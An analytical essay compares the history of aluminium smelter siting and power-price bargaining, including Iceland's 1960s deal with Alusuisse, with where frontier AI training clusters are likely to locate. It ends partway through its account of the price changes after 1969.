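# What the history of aluminium smelter siting predicts about where frontier AI compute will locate

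## Why compare AI training clusters with aluminium smelters?

An aluminium smelter is a plant that turns alumina, a white powder refined from ore, into metal by passing a very large electric current through it. A training cluster is a large group of linked AI chips that work as one machine to develop an AI model. The technologies have little in common, but both need so much electricity that its supply limits where companies can build. Through much of the twentieth century, aluminium companies chose countries for their electricity and bargained with governments over its price, leaving a long record of where they built plants and who benefited. AI developers began looking for power on the same scale only in the last few years. The smelter record may help forecast where they will build their largest clusters and which governments will benefit.

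The location of these machines affects who can supervise the companies that use them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that governments can regulate AI more effectively through computing hardware than through data, algorithms or finished models, which are easy to copy. A hall full of chips is a physical object that draws enough power for outsiders to detect it. Its operator can shut a customer out, and regulators can measure how much computing it does. Because very few companies can make the chips, a government with authority over those companies can block a sale.

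More than one government can have a claim on the same cluster. The host government has authority over the territory where the cluster stands. The operating company's home government can give it orders about its conduct abroad. A government that controls the sale of advanced chips can attach conditions to the export licences that permit their sale to a given buyer or country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operated 18 per cent of them, but 48 per cent by investment value. The estimate is rough because it uses investment as a stand-in for computing capacity, and because the researchers could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the value. Still, a country can host a cluster, and even help to pay for it, while a foreign government keeps legal authority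 over the operator.

According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), only about a tenth of the computing power behind frontier AI, the most capable models, is outside American or Chinese control. The figure comes from an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Land and electricity may be among the few things other countries have to bargain with.

### From ore to metal

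Aluminium production starts with bauxite, an ore. A refinery chemically removes the ore's impurities and water, leaving alumina, a compound of aluminium and oxygen. *Foreign Investment and the Bargaining Process* (Skúlason 1994), a thesis on Iceland's smelters, reports that four to six kilograms of bauxite yield two kilograms of alumina, which yield one kilogram of aluminium.

The last step, extracting the metal from alumina, is the hard one. Heating iron ore with carbon removes its oxygen, but aluminium holds its oxygen too tightly for that, and alumina melts only above 2,000°C. The Hall-Héroult process, which dates from 1886, avoids both problems. Workers dissolve the alumina in molten cryolite, a fluoride mineral, at about 950°C and run direct current through the bath between carbon electrodes. The current separates the aluminium from the oxygen, which combines with the carbon of the upper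 electrode and leaves as gas. The liquid metal is denser than the bath, so it sinks to the bottom of the cell, where workers siphon it off. A typical smelter runs several hundred of these cells, or pots. If the power fails for more than four or five hours, their contents freeze and the pots are expensive to repair.

Electricity drives the chemical reaction in aluminium smelting, so better engineering can reduce the amount needed but never eliminate it. *Strategic Loads* (Seo, 2026), a summary of research by the American energy-security group SAFE, puts consumption at 13 to 16 megawatt-hours per tonne of metal and electricity at roughly 40 per cent of production cost. (A megawatt is a rate of electricity use; a megawatt-hour is the energy used at that rate in one hour.) The industry's standard measure, defined in the International Aluminium Institute's *Primary Aluminium Smelting Energy Intensity*,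 includes electricity for converting alternating to direct current and for pollution controls. It excludes casting the metal and making the carbon electrodes, so a plant that also does these on site uses somewhat more than the measure counts.

Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes 13 to 16 megawatt-hours of electricity, so every extra $10 per megawatt-hour adds $130 to $160 to the cost of a tonne. Seo writes that a new American smelter needs decades of power at around $40 per megawatt-hour, while the average American industrial customer paid $81 in 2024. An owner paying that average would spend about $530 to $660 more per tonne than one paying $40, and would have to sell the metal in the same world market.

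Aluminium smelters use a lot of electricity, even by the standards of a national grid. SAFE's *Grid Power, Industrial Might* (2025) puts a single smelter's consumption at about 11 million megawatt-hours a year, similar to that of Boston or Nashville. That is a steady draw of about 1,250 megawatts, which is consistent with a new plant making 750,000 tonnes a year. Many working smelters are smaller. Tomago, in the Australian state of New South Wales, uses 850 megawatts, equivalent to 12 per cent of the state's generation according to Argus Media.

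Skúlason explains that aluminium smelters are built near their power supply because freight is only a fraction of the cost of smelting, whereas electricity is the cost that varies most from place to place, and it is cheapest in the region that generates it. By the figures Skúlason collected, smelters in 1982 paid $6.45 per megawatt-hour in Iceland and $56 in Japan. At 15 megawatt-hours a tonne, electricity cost about $97 for each tonne of aluminium in Iceland and $840 in Japan. Iceland could not export its hydropower by cable, but ships could bring alumina in and take aluminium out, which is why the trade nicknamed the metal "congealed electricity". A European company of the period might mine and refine bauxite in Africa, smelt in Norway and roll the metal in central Europe, near its buyers.

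### What happens inside a training cluster

Training is the stage at which a developer makes a model. The chips pass enormous quantities of text, images or other data through a network of adjustable numbers, and software repeatedly adjusts those numbers to improve the model's performance. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. One training run takes vastly more computing than one answer, but a popular service produces billions of answers. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that inference used about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025, and research and training used the rest.

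During training the chips constantly exchange intermediate results, so builders pack them close together. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, written in late 2025, describes a standard Nvidia rack as a cabinet just over two metres tall that holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts. That is about as much power as 100 American homes use, and ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so pumps push liquid through metal plates fixed to the chips. Thousands of these racks make a cluster. The Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, designed for OpenAI, has a planned capacity of 1,200 megawatts, nearly as much as the 750,000-tonne smelter draws.

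No customer waits for a response during a training run. Data goes in at the start, and weeks or months later the developer has a file that can be copied to any other data centre over a fibre-optic line. Distance from users could matter only for inference, and even there it usually matters little. In an example from Epoch AI, a signal travels through fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so it takes 12.5 milliseconds to get from Texas to New York and about 50 to reach Tokyo. A model that produces 100 words a second takes ten seconds to write a 1,000-word reply, so a user in Tokyo would not notice the extra delay. Self-driving cars and some video games are exceptions that do need a nearby machine.

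The comparison with smelters would weaken if developers split each training run among many small sites with modest power supplies, since nobody would then need a single enormous connection. Epoch AI thought this was possible but not yet necessary. On the trends of late 2025, Microsoft's Fairwater site would have about twice as many chips as the largest training run would need two years later. Splitting a run also adds network links that can fail, but it would let developers use spare power wherever it existed. Epoch AI's best guess was that single-site training would remain the norm for those two years.

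### Where the likeness holds and where it may not

Aluminium smelters and AI training clusters both need hundreds of megawatts, day and night. *Powering up American Aluminum* (2025), a paper from the Aluminum Association, the American industry's trade body, says that utilities used to prize smelters as customers because they bought large blocks of electricity around the clock, all year, which made it easier to balance changes in household demand. Data-centre owners also want constant power, and they keep diesel generators on site because idle chips are very expensive to own.

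Both industries also have few large buyers of power. According to figures reproduced by Skúlason, six companies held 86 per cent of the world's smelting capacity in 1955 and 63 per cent in 1979. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. When a government courts one of these companies, the company can collect offers from other countries and use them to bargain for better terms, as aluminium companies did.

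In Kentucky, a data centre is set to replace a smelter. Century Aluminum's plant in Hancock County stopped production in 2022, after more than fifty years, because of high electricity costs, and more than 600 people lost their jobs. AL Circle's *Kentucky's former aluminium smelter and uranium plant find new role* reports that the site kept its 482-megawatt grid connection. In February 2026 a buyer acquired the site to redevelop it as a data centre. Smelters and data centres now compete for the same grid connections, and according to Seo, the smelters are losing.

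Smelters and AI clusters differ enough in cost and lifespan that the smelter record could mislead. The Aluminum Association estimates that a 750,000-tonne smelter can cost $6 billion or more. Epoch AI puts Abilene, which has a similar electrical load, at $32 billion, and computing equipment is the biggest expense in such a project. That equipment also becomes outdated faster than a smelter. The Kentucky smelter worked for half a century, but the computing that goes into frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year, so a cluster that leads the field when it opens may be middling three years later.

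An AI developer can leave a site more easily than a smelter owner can. Nobody can move a line of pots, which is why heavy industry fits the political economist Raymond Vernon's "obsolescing bargain" so well, in which a foreign investor loses bargaining power once its money is sunk in the host country. An AI developer can save a half-trained model and continue training it elsewhere, if it can find the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent nearly all the hardware they use, so the company with money sunk in a site is often the hardware's owner rather than the AI developer.

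Advanced AI chips have no real counterpart in the aluminium industry. Aluminium companies spent a century arguing about prices, but no single government controlled the world's supply of the alumina, carbon or power that smelters needed. Since October 2022, the United States has barred or restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to Chinese organisations. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, observes that a country that dominates such an input exercises its power through export licences rather than prices.

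### Three predictions

The simplest reading of the smelter record is that clusters will go where power is cheapest. If so, the largest ones should gather in regions with abundant hydropower or gas, including countries with no AI industry of their own. Host governments with good rivers or gas fields would have a lasting advantage, because rivals cannot reproduce those resources. We would also expect developers to wait to build until they have secured a low power price for many years. Century Aluminum, for example, announced plans for a $5 billion smelter in March 2024, but Canary Media reported more than a year later that the company still had not chosen a site because it had not secured its power supply.

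Some evidence already counts against this prediction. Molly Beerman, finance chief of the aluminium company Alcoa, told an investor conference in December 2025 that American smelters generally pay $30 to $40 per megawatt-hour while data centres will pay more than $100, according to AL Circle's *Rising power costs put new smelters at risk, believes Alcoa*. Seo estimates that data centres can sustain about $115. Both speak for an industry that is being outbid and wants help with its power bills, so they have a motive to stress the gap. Even if the figures are right, they show only what developers will pay when they must. A developer choosing between two otherwise equal sites might still take the one with cheaper power.

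The second possibility is that clusters go where a developer can get power soonest. Time to power is the wait between choosing a site and receiving electricity there. It can be long because some electrical equipment has lead times of more than five years, according to the Aluminum Association. xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days after hearing that the job would take two years. If speed governs the choice, we should expect developers to pay extra for sites with an existing connection, such as a closed smelter, and to install their own gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid, as the builders at Abilene did for the campus's initial supply. We should also expect them to accept curtailment, in which the supplier or grid operator cuts their electricity at times of peak demand, if that gets them connected earlier. The host's advantage would be real but temporary, because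 other places can also build power lines and order turbines.

The third prediction is that electricity matters only among the places where the government that controls the chips allows them to go. In an IMF article (2025), electricity is AI's first constraint and semiconductors are the second; this prediction reverses the order. If it is right, countries with plenty of power would have no large clusters until Washington approved the chips, and would then gain them quickly. Projects with a finished substation would stall because they lacked a licence. A host government would have to bargain with the United States before it could bargain with a developer, and might have to give up some control over the cluster to get it.

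Sites inside the United States do little to distinguish the three predictions. All three would favour Texas, which has abundant natural gas and light regulation, and where a company needs no export licence for its chips. China is a much better test. Epoch AI calculated that 30,000 megawatts of AI data centres, the upper end of its forecast for the United States in late 2027, would equal about 5 per cent of American generating capacity, 90 per cent of Britain's and only 2.5 per cent of China's. If electricity were all that mattered, China should find it easier than the United States or Britain to house the largest clusters. If it falls well short of them, the most likely explanation is restricted access to chips.

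## Where were smelters built, and why there?

The prediction that AI clusters will go where power is cheapest assumes that smelters did, which was true in the industry's early decades and again after the oil crises of the 1970s. In the 1960s, though, aluminium companies built heavily in Western Europe and Japan, which had little cheap electricity. Governments have also kept smelters open, helped to close them and tried to attract new ones for reasons other than the price of power.

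### Waterfalls and public dams

The first smelters stood beside waterfalls because engineers could not yet send large amounts of electricity very far. The Pittsburgh Reduction Company, later renamed Alcoa, began making aluminium in Pittsburgh in 1888 and moved its smelting to Niagara Falls in 1895, when a large hydroelectric station opened there. A few years later it added a plant at Massena, on the St Lawrence River in northern New York, where Alcoa still makes aluminium. Companies in Switzerland, Scotland and Quebec chose their sites for the same reason. The world made only about 7,000 tonnes of aluminium in 1900, which a smelter producing 750,000 tonnes a year would make in less than four days.

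American aluminium output rose from roughly 150,000 tonnes in 1939 to more than 800,000 in 1943, because aircraft makers needed light metal for the Second World War. The federal government paid for many of the new plants, and several ran on electricity from its dams on the Columbia River. *Why history provides a cautionary tale for aluminium* (Hotter, 2022) traces the later cluster of smelters in the Pacific Northwest to this wartime growth. Power there was cheap because the government, which also wanted the metal, had built the dams.

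Demand kept growing in peacetime as producers found new uses such as cans, foil and window frames. According to Skúlason, aluminium production grew three times as fast as steel production in the decade after the war. The industrial countries had already dammed many of their best rivers, so companies had to decide where the next plants would get their power.

### The 1960s: building near the customer

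A 1968 review in *Resources*, the magazine of the American research institute Resources for the Future, reported that companies were building most of their new smelters in industrial countries. Many observers had expected the industry to move to poorer countries with large undeveloped rivers, and those industrial countries to import the metal.

Britain was the most surprising case, because it had little hydropower, made almost no aluminium and charged no tariff on imports of the raw metal. When the government asked whether companies might smelt there, it received many proposals, and three plants with a combined capacity of 260,000 tonnes were soon in development. One would use coal. The other two would buy electricity from state-owned nuclear stations, each taking about a fifth of a large reactor's output and giving the station a steady customer. West Germany had 170,000 tonnes of new capacity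 scheduled, to run at first on brown coal, and planned to reach 500,000. Japan expected to more than double its capacity by adding over 500,000 tonnes powered by coal, gas and fuel oil.

In 1972, the year before the first oil shock, the United States had about 40 per cent of the smelting capacity outside the communist countries. Western Europe had 27 per cent, Japan 10.5, Canada 10, and Australia and New Zealand together only 3. The location of the ore mattered little, since Latin America and the Caribbean mined 45 per cent of the bauxite but had 2 per cent of the smelting capacity. These figures come from *Transnational Corporations in the Bauxite Industry of Caribbean Countries* (1979), a paper by CEPAL, the United Nations economic commission for Latin America.

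Merton Peck, a Yale economist, explained in *Resources* in the late 1980s that companies had passed over the cheapest power because they thought it important to be close to their customers, the factories that roll and shape the metal. Energy was cheap in the 1960s and its price varied little from place to place, so building near those factories added little to a company's costs. For example, if electricity costs $3 more per megawatt-hour at one site than at another, a tonne of aluminium costs about $45 more to make there, which a company might accept to be near its customers.

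The places with cheaper power also had drawbacks. In Brazil and Australia a company had to spend heavily on infrastructure before it could make any metal, and in Canada one producer, Alcan, dominated the industry. Skúlason notes that smelter owners also look for a politically secure country because a smelter costs so much. CEPAL estimates that the six largest aluminium companies had about 90 per cent of their smelting capacity in industrialised countries, although they got much of their bauxite from developing ones.

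Government policy also affected where smelters were built, though its role differed between countries. Peck argues that Japan's smelters could grow and survive only with tariff protection, an undervalued yen and cheap oil. The British and West German governments encouraged smelting because they expected nuclear power to be cheap. Policy mattered least in the United States, where new firms entered the business because demand was growing fast.

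### How the oil shocks moved the industry

Oil prices jumped in 1973 and again in 1979, which raised the price of electricity much more in countries that generated it from oil than in countries with hydropower or cheap coal. Peck found that oil in 1985, though below its 1980 peak, still cost about 70 per cent more than in 1972 after adjusting for inflation. Higher energy prices hurt every smelter, and the wider price differences between countries gave companies a reason to move.

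The table below shows what smelters paid for electricity in 1982, using Peck's figures as reproduced by Skúlason. The last column shows the electricity cost of making a tonne of aluminium, assuming 15 megawatt-hours a tonne.

| Country | Price per megawatt-hour | Electricity cost per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | $8–16 | $120–240 |
| Brazil | $13–17 | $195–255 |
| Greece | $15 | $225 |
| Australia | $15–19 | $225–285 |
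| Norway | $20 | $300 |
| West Germany | $25 | $375 |
| France | $26 | $390 |
| United States | $25–38 | $375–570 |
| Italy | $35 | $525 |
| Japan | $56 | $840 |

A Japanese smelter paid at least $600 more than a Canadian one for the electricity to make each tonne of aluminium. No saving on freight or convenience to customers could make up for that. Companies looking for new sites turned to Australia, Brazil and Canada, which Peck called the "ABC countries".

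Between 1970 and 1990, according to figures collected by Skúlason, aluminium production rose from about 165,000 tonnes to 1.8 million in South America and Mexico, from about 200,000 tonnes to 1.5 million in Oceania (mainly Australia), and from just under 1 million tonnes to 1.6 million in Canada. The United States made slightly more aluminium in 1990 than in 1970, but its share of the world total fell from 36 per cent to 22. At first, then, the industry moved mainly because companies built new plants elsewhere, while many of the old ones kept running.

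Old plants survive because the construction money is already spent and closing is expensive. Skúlason points out that shutting a smelter and reopening it later can cost millions of dollars. Contracts for power and alumina also often require minimum purchases. An owner who thinks a slump is temporary will therefore run at a loss for a while. Peck adds that before 1980 growing demand allowed smelting to shift to new locations through new construction. Once consumption stopped growing, around 1980, high-cost countries had to close plants if low-cost ones were to expand.

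The ABC countries had to bargain with smelting companies over the gains from cheap power, because few places had such power and only a handful of large companies wanted to buy it for smelting. If one government offered a discount, others tended to match it. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public power company, set off a wave of planned smelters when it offered new plants electricity at $8 per megawatt-hour for their first five years. Peck thought that such competition could push the price below what the power was worth in other uses, and that this might already have happened in Canada. Some Brazilian economists suspected the same of the huge power projects in their country's north. In Australia, labour unions also demanded a share of the gains, and Peck suspected that the country had bargained away its advantage altogether.

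### Japan closes its smelters

Japan is the clearest test of whether expensive power can drive an industry out of a country. Its smelting capacity peaked at about 1.6 million tonnes in the late 1970s, and much of it depended on electricity from imported oil. According to Peck, Japan had closed more than half of its 1975 capacity by 1983. Hotter reports that the industry eventually disappeared.

The government and the aluminium companies planned the closures together and spread the losses among the companies' shareholders, industrial groups and lending banks, and the state. Peck concedes that the market alone might have closed the plants faster, but he thinks that if the companies had faced the whole loss, they might have campaigned for subsidies to keep the smelters running.

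Japanese companies that lost smelters at home built others abroad, including in Brazil, and gained from the cheap power there. Dick Evans, a former aluminium executive whom Hotter interviewed, describes a strategic decision to shut the domestic smelters and use Japanese technology to expand overseas. Japan therefore kept a share of the production, which was easier to accept than complete dependence on foreign suppliers.

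Peck says that tariff cuts and a stronger yen had already made Japanese smelting uncompetitive in the early 1970s, before oil prices jumped, so the industry might have shrunk even without the oil shocks, though probably more slowly. Japan is therefore only limited evidence that expensive power closes smelters. Its plants had depended on government support from the start, and after 1973 that support would have cost far more.

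### Western Europe keeps its smelters open

Western Europe lost its competitive position too, but few of its smelters closed in the years after the oil shocks. Governments kept them open with subsidies or cheap electricity, mainly to protect jobs. West Germany also needed customers for its expensive coal and nuclear power. Manufacturers that used aluminium liked having a supplier nearby, especially when taxpayers covered part of the cost.

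Peck found this policy hard to justify, because the social costs of unemployment could justify subsidising almost any industry, and aluminium smelting employs few people for the money invested. He attributed the difference to general economic policy, since Japan tried to shift resources towards industries that could compete abroad, while Western European governments tried to save jobs in existing industries.

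Britain and West Germany had encouraged companies to build smelters on the basis of a price forecast that proved wrong. By the late 1970s nuclear power had turned out to be much more expensive than anyone had expected, and Peck thought European smelting might well have become uncompetitive even if oil had stayed cheap.

Subsidies delayed the closures for decades but could not prevent them. As Hotter explains, state involvement, long power contracts and concern about unemployment had partly shielded European plants from swings in energy prices. This protection weakened as European power prices rose and Chinese production pushed down the price of aluminium. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, gas and electricity prices soared. European producers idled more than 900,000 tonnes of capacity in under a year, by the industry association's count, in countries from Spain to Slovakia. Evans expected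 the older plants to close for good and the more modern ones to restart when conditions improved, as American smelters had done in earlier crises.

### The Gulf, Iceland and China

*Resources*, in its review of 1968, mentioned a plan for a smelter in Bahrain that would run on the island's plentiful natural gas. The plan looked minor next to the projects in rich countries. By 2021 the Middle East was making 5.9 million tonnes of aluminium a year, compared with 3.8 million in North America, according to Hotter. Gulf states had abundant gas and were willing to own smelters themselves. The sovereign wealth funds of Dubai and Abu Dhabi jointly own Emirates Global Aluminium, which makes about 4% of the world's aluminium.

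Iceland followed the same logic on a much smaller scale, with rivers instead of gas. It had far more hydropower than its small population could use. Its first smelter opened in 1969 after years of negotiation with the Swiss company Alusuisse, and the smelter's output rose from about 23,000 tonnes in 1970 to 77,000 in 1990.

China's rise was far larger. In 2021 it made almost 39 million of the world's 67.2 million tonnes, or 58 per cent. Cheap coal was one reason, but Evans also points to local governments, which owned many of the power plants and smelters, wanted to keep output up, and went on producing even when the return on the capital did not justify it. Such a government could accept a poor return because it also cared about jobs, tax revenue and a market for its coal.

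Inside China, companies have moved towards cheap power more than once. Much of the early growth was in eastern and central provinces such as Shandong and Henan, near coal mines and customers. In the 2010s producers built heavily in Xinjiang, in the far north-west, where coal was cheaper because it was far from other buyers. Then some turned to Yunnan, a south-western province with large rivers for hydropower. China Hongqiao, one of the biggest producers, decided in 2019 to move about 2 million tonnes of capacity there from Shandong.

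Smelters moved to Yunnan partly for cheap power and partly because of government policy. In 2017 the central government capped national smelting capacity at about 45 million tonnes, so a company that wanted a new plant generally had to close an old one or buy the right to its capacity. Beijing also wanted less pollution from coal. Within those limits, Yunnan attracted smelters because it had cheap hydropower and its officials were eager for industry. But hydropower is less dependable than coal power, and between 2021 and 2023 Yunnan's authorities repeatedly told smelters to cut production when electricity ran short.

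### Tariffs and the planned smelter in Oklahoma

The United States had 33 working smelters in 1980, the last year in which a new one opened. Today it has four, which made about 670,000 tonnes in 2024, less than 1 per cent of the world's output, as Gallucci reports in *US aluminum producers need cheap, clean power*. The Aluminum Association mostly blames the decline on changes to the electricity market that began in the late 1970s and ended many cheap long-term power arrangements. Gallucci also cites the surge in inexpensive Chinese metal after 2001.

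Cheap gas alone did not revive American aluminium smelting. When the fracking boom lowered gas prices around 2010, several companies tried to build or restart gas-powered smelters. All of them failed, Evans told Hotter, because gas producers would not sign contracts longer than seven to ten years. A smelter's owners need much longer to recover their investment.

In 2025 the Trump administration raised the tariff on imported aluminium from 25 to 50 per cent. By January 2026, according to S&P Global (2026), American buyers were paying a premium of 96.8 cents a pound over the world price, nearly four times the premium a year earlier, mainly because of the tariff. The increase comes to about $1,600 a tonne, or more than $100 for each of the 15 megawatt-hours needed to make a tonne. While the tariff lasts, an American smelter could in principle pay as much for electricity as a data centre. But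 a president could lower the tariff long before a new smelter had repaid its cost, so a company planning one still needs cheap power.

The main test of the policy is a smelter planned for Inola, near Tulsa, Oklahoma. Emirates Global Aluminium announced the $4 billion project in May 2025, during President Trump's tour of the Gulf. *Emirates Global to build US aluminum plant touted by Trump next year* links the project to Trump's demand that oil-rich Gulf states invest in America to avoid tariffs. In January 2026 Century Aluminum, which had been looking for a site for its own smelter, joined as a partner with a 40 per cent stake. The plant is now supposed to make 750,000 tonnes a year, more than all four existing American smelters combined made in 2024.

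Public money and political favours run through the whole plan:

- Oklahoma has offered more than $275 million in incentives, and its agreement with Emirates Global Aluminium includes discounted electricity, according to OK Energy Today's *Aluminum plant proposed for Inola becomes a joint venture* (2026). The local utility has bought a 795-megawatt gas plant, partly to serve a large industrial customer.
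- The federal Department of Energy selected Century for a grant of up to $500 million under President Biden. Century's chief executive, Jesse Gary, says the money will support the Oklahoma plant, as Canary Media's *It takes two aluminum firms to build one power-hungry smelter, apparently* reports.
- Century expects to import some aluminium at a 25 per cent tariff instead of 50, up to its share of the smelter's annual output. Johansen (2026), in *Century Aluminum Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, reports that this relief could begin as soon as the partners commit to build, years before the plant makes any metal.

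The tariff relief could be worth more than the power discount. Century's share of production would be 300,000 tonnes a year. At the price of $3,150 a tonne that the company expected for the last quarter of 2026, paying half the duty on that share would save about $236 million a year. Spread over all the electricity the smelter would use, the saving is roughly $21 per megawatt-hour, about half of the $40 that the industry regards as the most a new American smelter can afford for power.

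In return, Gary promises more than 1,000 permanent jobs at the plant, or one for about every $4 million invested. Peck's puzzle about European subsidies applies here too, since governments that mainly wanted jobs could create them more cheaply. Federal officials stress supply instead. The United States imports roughly 60 per cent of the new aluminium it uses, and the companies and the Justice Department have invoked national security in defending the project.

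Even with this support, the partners have not secured the site. Inola's council had backed the smelter for years but turned against it in 2026 and suspended permits in June. In September the council extended the suspension until 7 April 2027, when residents will vote on whether to allow the plant, Scheyder (2026) reports in *Explainer-What's next for Trump's aluminum smelter project in Oklahoma?* Oklahoma's attorney general, Gentner Drummond, has also sued to block the plant on environmental grounds. The companies tried to move the case to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court. Trump said 20 other sites would be glad to have the smelter.

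In early November 2026, according to Johansen, the partners had agreed on most of the financing terms and were finalizing a power contract. They had not made a final decision to invest. Construction was originally scheduled to start by the end of 2026, with the first metal produced by the end of the decade.

### When cheap power decided the location

Companies moved for cheap power when it saved them hundreds of dollars per tonne of metal. When power prices differed by only a few dollars per megawatt-hour, as Peck describes for the 1960s, they preferred to build near their customers. They also needed the low price to last. Quebec's rivers and the Gulf's gas could supply a plant for decades, but American gas producers would not commit to supplying one for long enough, and British planners relied on cheap nuclear power that never arrived. Cheap power at a remote site was useful only if the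 site also had ports, roads and a government that investors trusted.

Cheap power had less influence where governments were willing to support smelters. Tariffs protected Japan's smelters until the early 1970s, subsidies preserved Western Europe's, and local governments in China accepted low returns to keep theirs busy. This support could last for decades, but it became more expensive as the price gap widened, and Japan ended its support while Europe continued. Power prices also affected new plants more than old ones, because a company choosing a site could compare prices across the world, while the owner of a working smelter had to weigh a high electricity bill against losing its investment in the plant.

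## How did companies and governments agree on a power price?

When aluminium companies compared power prices around the world, they were often comparing government offers of electricity from dams that nobody had built yet. Skúlason argues that geographers had mostly explained an industry's location by local differences in cost, but that governments and companies create many of those differences by negotiating. Even where there is a suitable river, someone has to build the dam and the harbour, set the taxes and decide how much pollution to allow. If Skúlason is right, a map of cheap electricity shows where a smelter could go, but not which country will get it or on what terms.

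Iceland's agreement with Alusuisse, a Swiss company that was then Europe's largest aluminium producer, shows how such a negotiation worked. Iceland's central bank kept the letters, drafts and notes in its library, and Skúlason read them once the confidential ones were old enough to be public. Skúlason's account leans towards the Icelandic side because it draws on interviews with Icelandic officials and the smelter's chairman, but with none of the Swiss negotiators.

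### Why Iceland wanted a smelter

Iceland depended on fish for its export income, and by 1960 its government wanted another industry. The country also needed more electricity. Harza, an American engineering firm, advised in 1962 that the cheapest source was a hydropower station at Búrfell, in the south, which would start at 105 megawatts and grow to 210. According to *Búrfell hydropower station* (2007), by the national power company Landsvirkjun, the station would produce very cheap electricity if it had buyers for most of its output from the start, but Icelandic demand was growing too slowly for that.

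The government considered three options. It could build several small stations for Icelandic customers, at a higher running cost. It could build the first half of Búrfell for the same customers, but it did not expect to raise the money. Or it could build all of Búrfell and sell much of the output to a smelter, which would produce electricity at about half the cost of the small stations. The government estimated that a smelter making 60,000 tonnes a year would use about half the power and pay for two-thirds of the construction.

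Lenders would finance the Búrfell dam only if they could count on a large customer for decades. The smelter agreement, printed in Althingi's *Frumvarp til laga um lagagildi samnings milli ríkisstjórnar Íslands og Swiss Aluminium* (1966), gave them one. It obliged the smelter company, ISAL, to pay for a minimum amount of electricity whether it used the power or not. If ISAL missed a payment, Alusuisse had to pay within ten days of receiving the demand. The Icelandic state in turn gave guarantees for Landsvirkjun and for the town that was to build the harbour. The World Bank provided about a third of the capital for Búrfell.

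Icelandic officials also felt they had little time. They expected nuclear power to undercut hydropower within 20 or 30 years, and they thought that African countries with both rivers and bauxite might soon become stable enough to attract the companies.

Opponents in parliament replied that Iceland was selling the power from its best site too cheaply. Búrfell would have met the country's needs until 1985 without a smelter, but with one, Iceland would have to build its next dam by 1976, at a higher cost per unit, and Icelanders would pay for it. This reasoning was sound, because a growing country has to replace the power it sells to a smelter for 25 years.

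### How the two sides settled on a price

Alusuisse wrote to Iceland's government in October 1960 about a smelter of 20,000 tonnes a year, and in June 1961 it sent a questionnaire. The two main questions were what power would cost at the smelter and how Iceland would raise the money for the power station, transmission lines and harbour. The company also asked about wages, taxes, freight from Rotterdam, and whether a government decree could prevent a strike. During the talks it finished a smelter in Norway, negotiated with West Germany and Sweden, and looked at sites in Africa, so it could compare Iceland's answers with those from other countries.

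Alusuisse wanted a price of about 2 mills per kilowatt-hour, and at most 2.5. (A mill is a tenth of a US cent, so one mill per kilowatt-hour equals one dollar per megawatt-hour.) Harza recommended 2.8 to 2.9 mills and warned the government that a price below 2.5 would not justify the project. The only price within both limits was 2.5 mills, and the two sides agreed on it in November 1963, with a tax that would depend on the power price.

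A year later the World Bank changed the deal by requiring the smelter to pay at least 2.5 mills for power plus a 33 per cent tax on profits. The bank had calculated that 2.5 mills would only cover the cost of supplying the power, so Iceland's profit had to come from the tax. It valued the tax at another 1.2 mills, for a total of 3.7 mills. Alusuisse's limit for power and tax together was 3.2 mills.

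Under the final agreement, the smelter would pay 3 mills a kilowatt-hour for power and a tax of $12.50 a tonne for six years, then 2.5 mills and $20. At 15 megawatt-hours a tonne, the change lowers the power bill by $7.50 a tonne and raises the tax by the same amount. In both periods, power and tax together come to about 3.8 mills a kilowatt-hour, slightly more than the World Bank's minimum and well above the company's stated limit. Opponents complained that 2.5 mills was the lowest price any European smelter paid for power, but Alusuisse also had to pay Iceland the tax.

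Iceland had a good reason to tax each tonne of aluminium instead of the smelter's profit. Alusuisse would sell alumina to its own smelter and buy the metal it produced, so it could set both prices to make the profit appear in another country. The tax per tonne would also rise with the world price of aluminium.

### The site and the other terms

Iceland's government wanted the smelter in the north, near the town of Akureyri, to slow migration to the Reykjavík area. Alusuisse preferred Straumsvík, on the coast just outside Reykjavík. In 1964 it estimated that a 30,000-tonne smelter would cost $21.7 million there and $24.5 million in the north. Iceland would also have to spend $5.6 million on a harbour, roads and housing in the north, compared with $2 million at Straumsvík. The company also worried about drift ice in the northern harbour and did not want to buy the pollution controls that a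 farming district would require.

Alusuisse got Straumsvík, which was also cheaper for the government because it was closer to Búrfell. The government required no pollution equipment there unless later research showed a need for it, and the smelter ran without any until 1980. To make up for the choice of site, the government set aside part of the smelter's taxes for jobs in other regions.

Alusuisse obtained full ownership and paid no import duties on machinery and raw materials. It wanted an agreement lasting 50 years but accepted 25, with two possible extensions of ten years each. It also wanted international arbitrators to settle disputes without relying only on Icelandic law. In October 1965 the government threatened to abandon the project over this. A day later the company accepted Icelandic law but kept the international arbitrators. The two sides signed in March 1966, and parliament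 approved the agreement after a month of debate, with a government majority of one.

### How the price changed after 1969

The smelter's power price was due to fall to 2.5 mills in October 1975, six years after the smelter opened, but after the first oil shock it rose instead. In December 1975 the Icelandic government and Swiss Aluminium signed an amendment that changed the power price and the tax and provided for a larger smelter (Althingi, *Frumvarp til laga um lagagildi viðaukasamnings milli ríkisstjórnar Íslands og Swiss Aluminium*, 1975).

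The new tax was much less sensitive to the price of aluminium. Supporters of the 1966 agreement had said that a 25 per cent rise in the metal price would lift the tax from $20 to $45 a tonne. Under the 1975 formula, the same percentage rise, from 40 to 50 cents a pound, would lift it only to $24.50. However, the total tax could not fall below 35 per cent of the smelter's profit. Iceland gave up some of the potential gain from high metal prices in return for a more dependable income.

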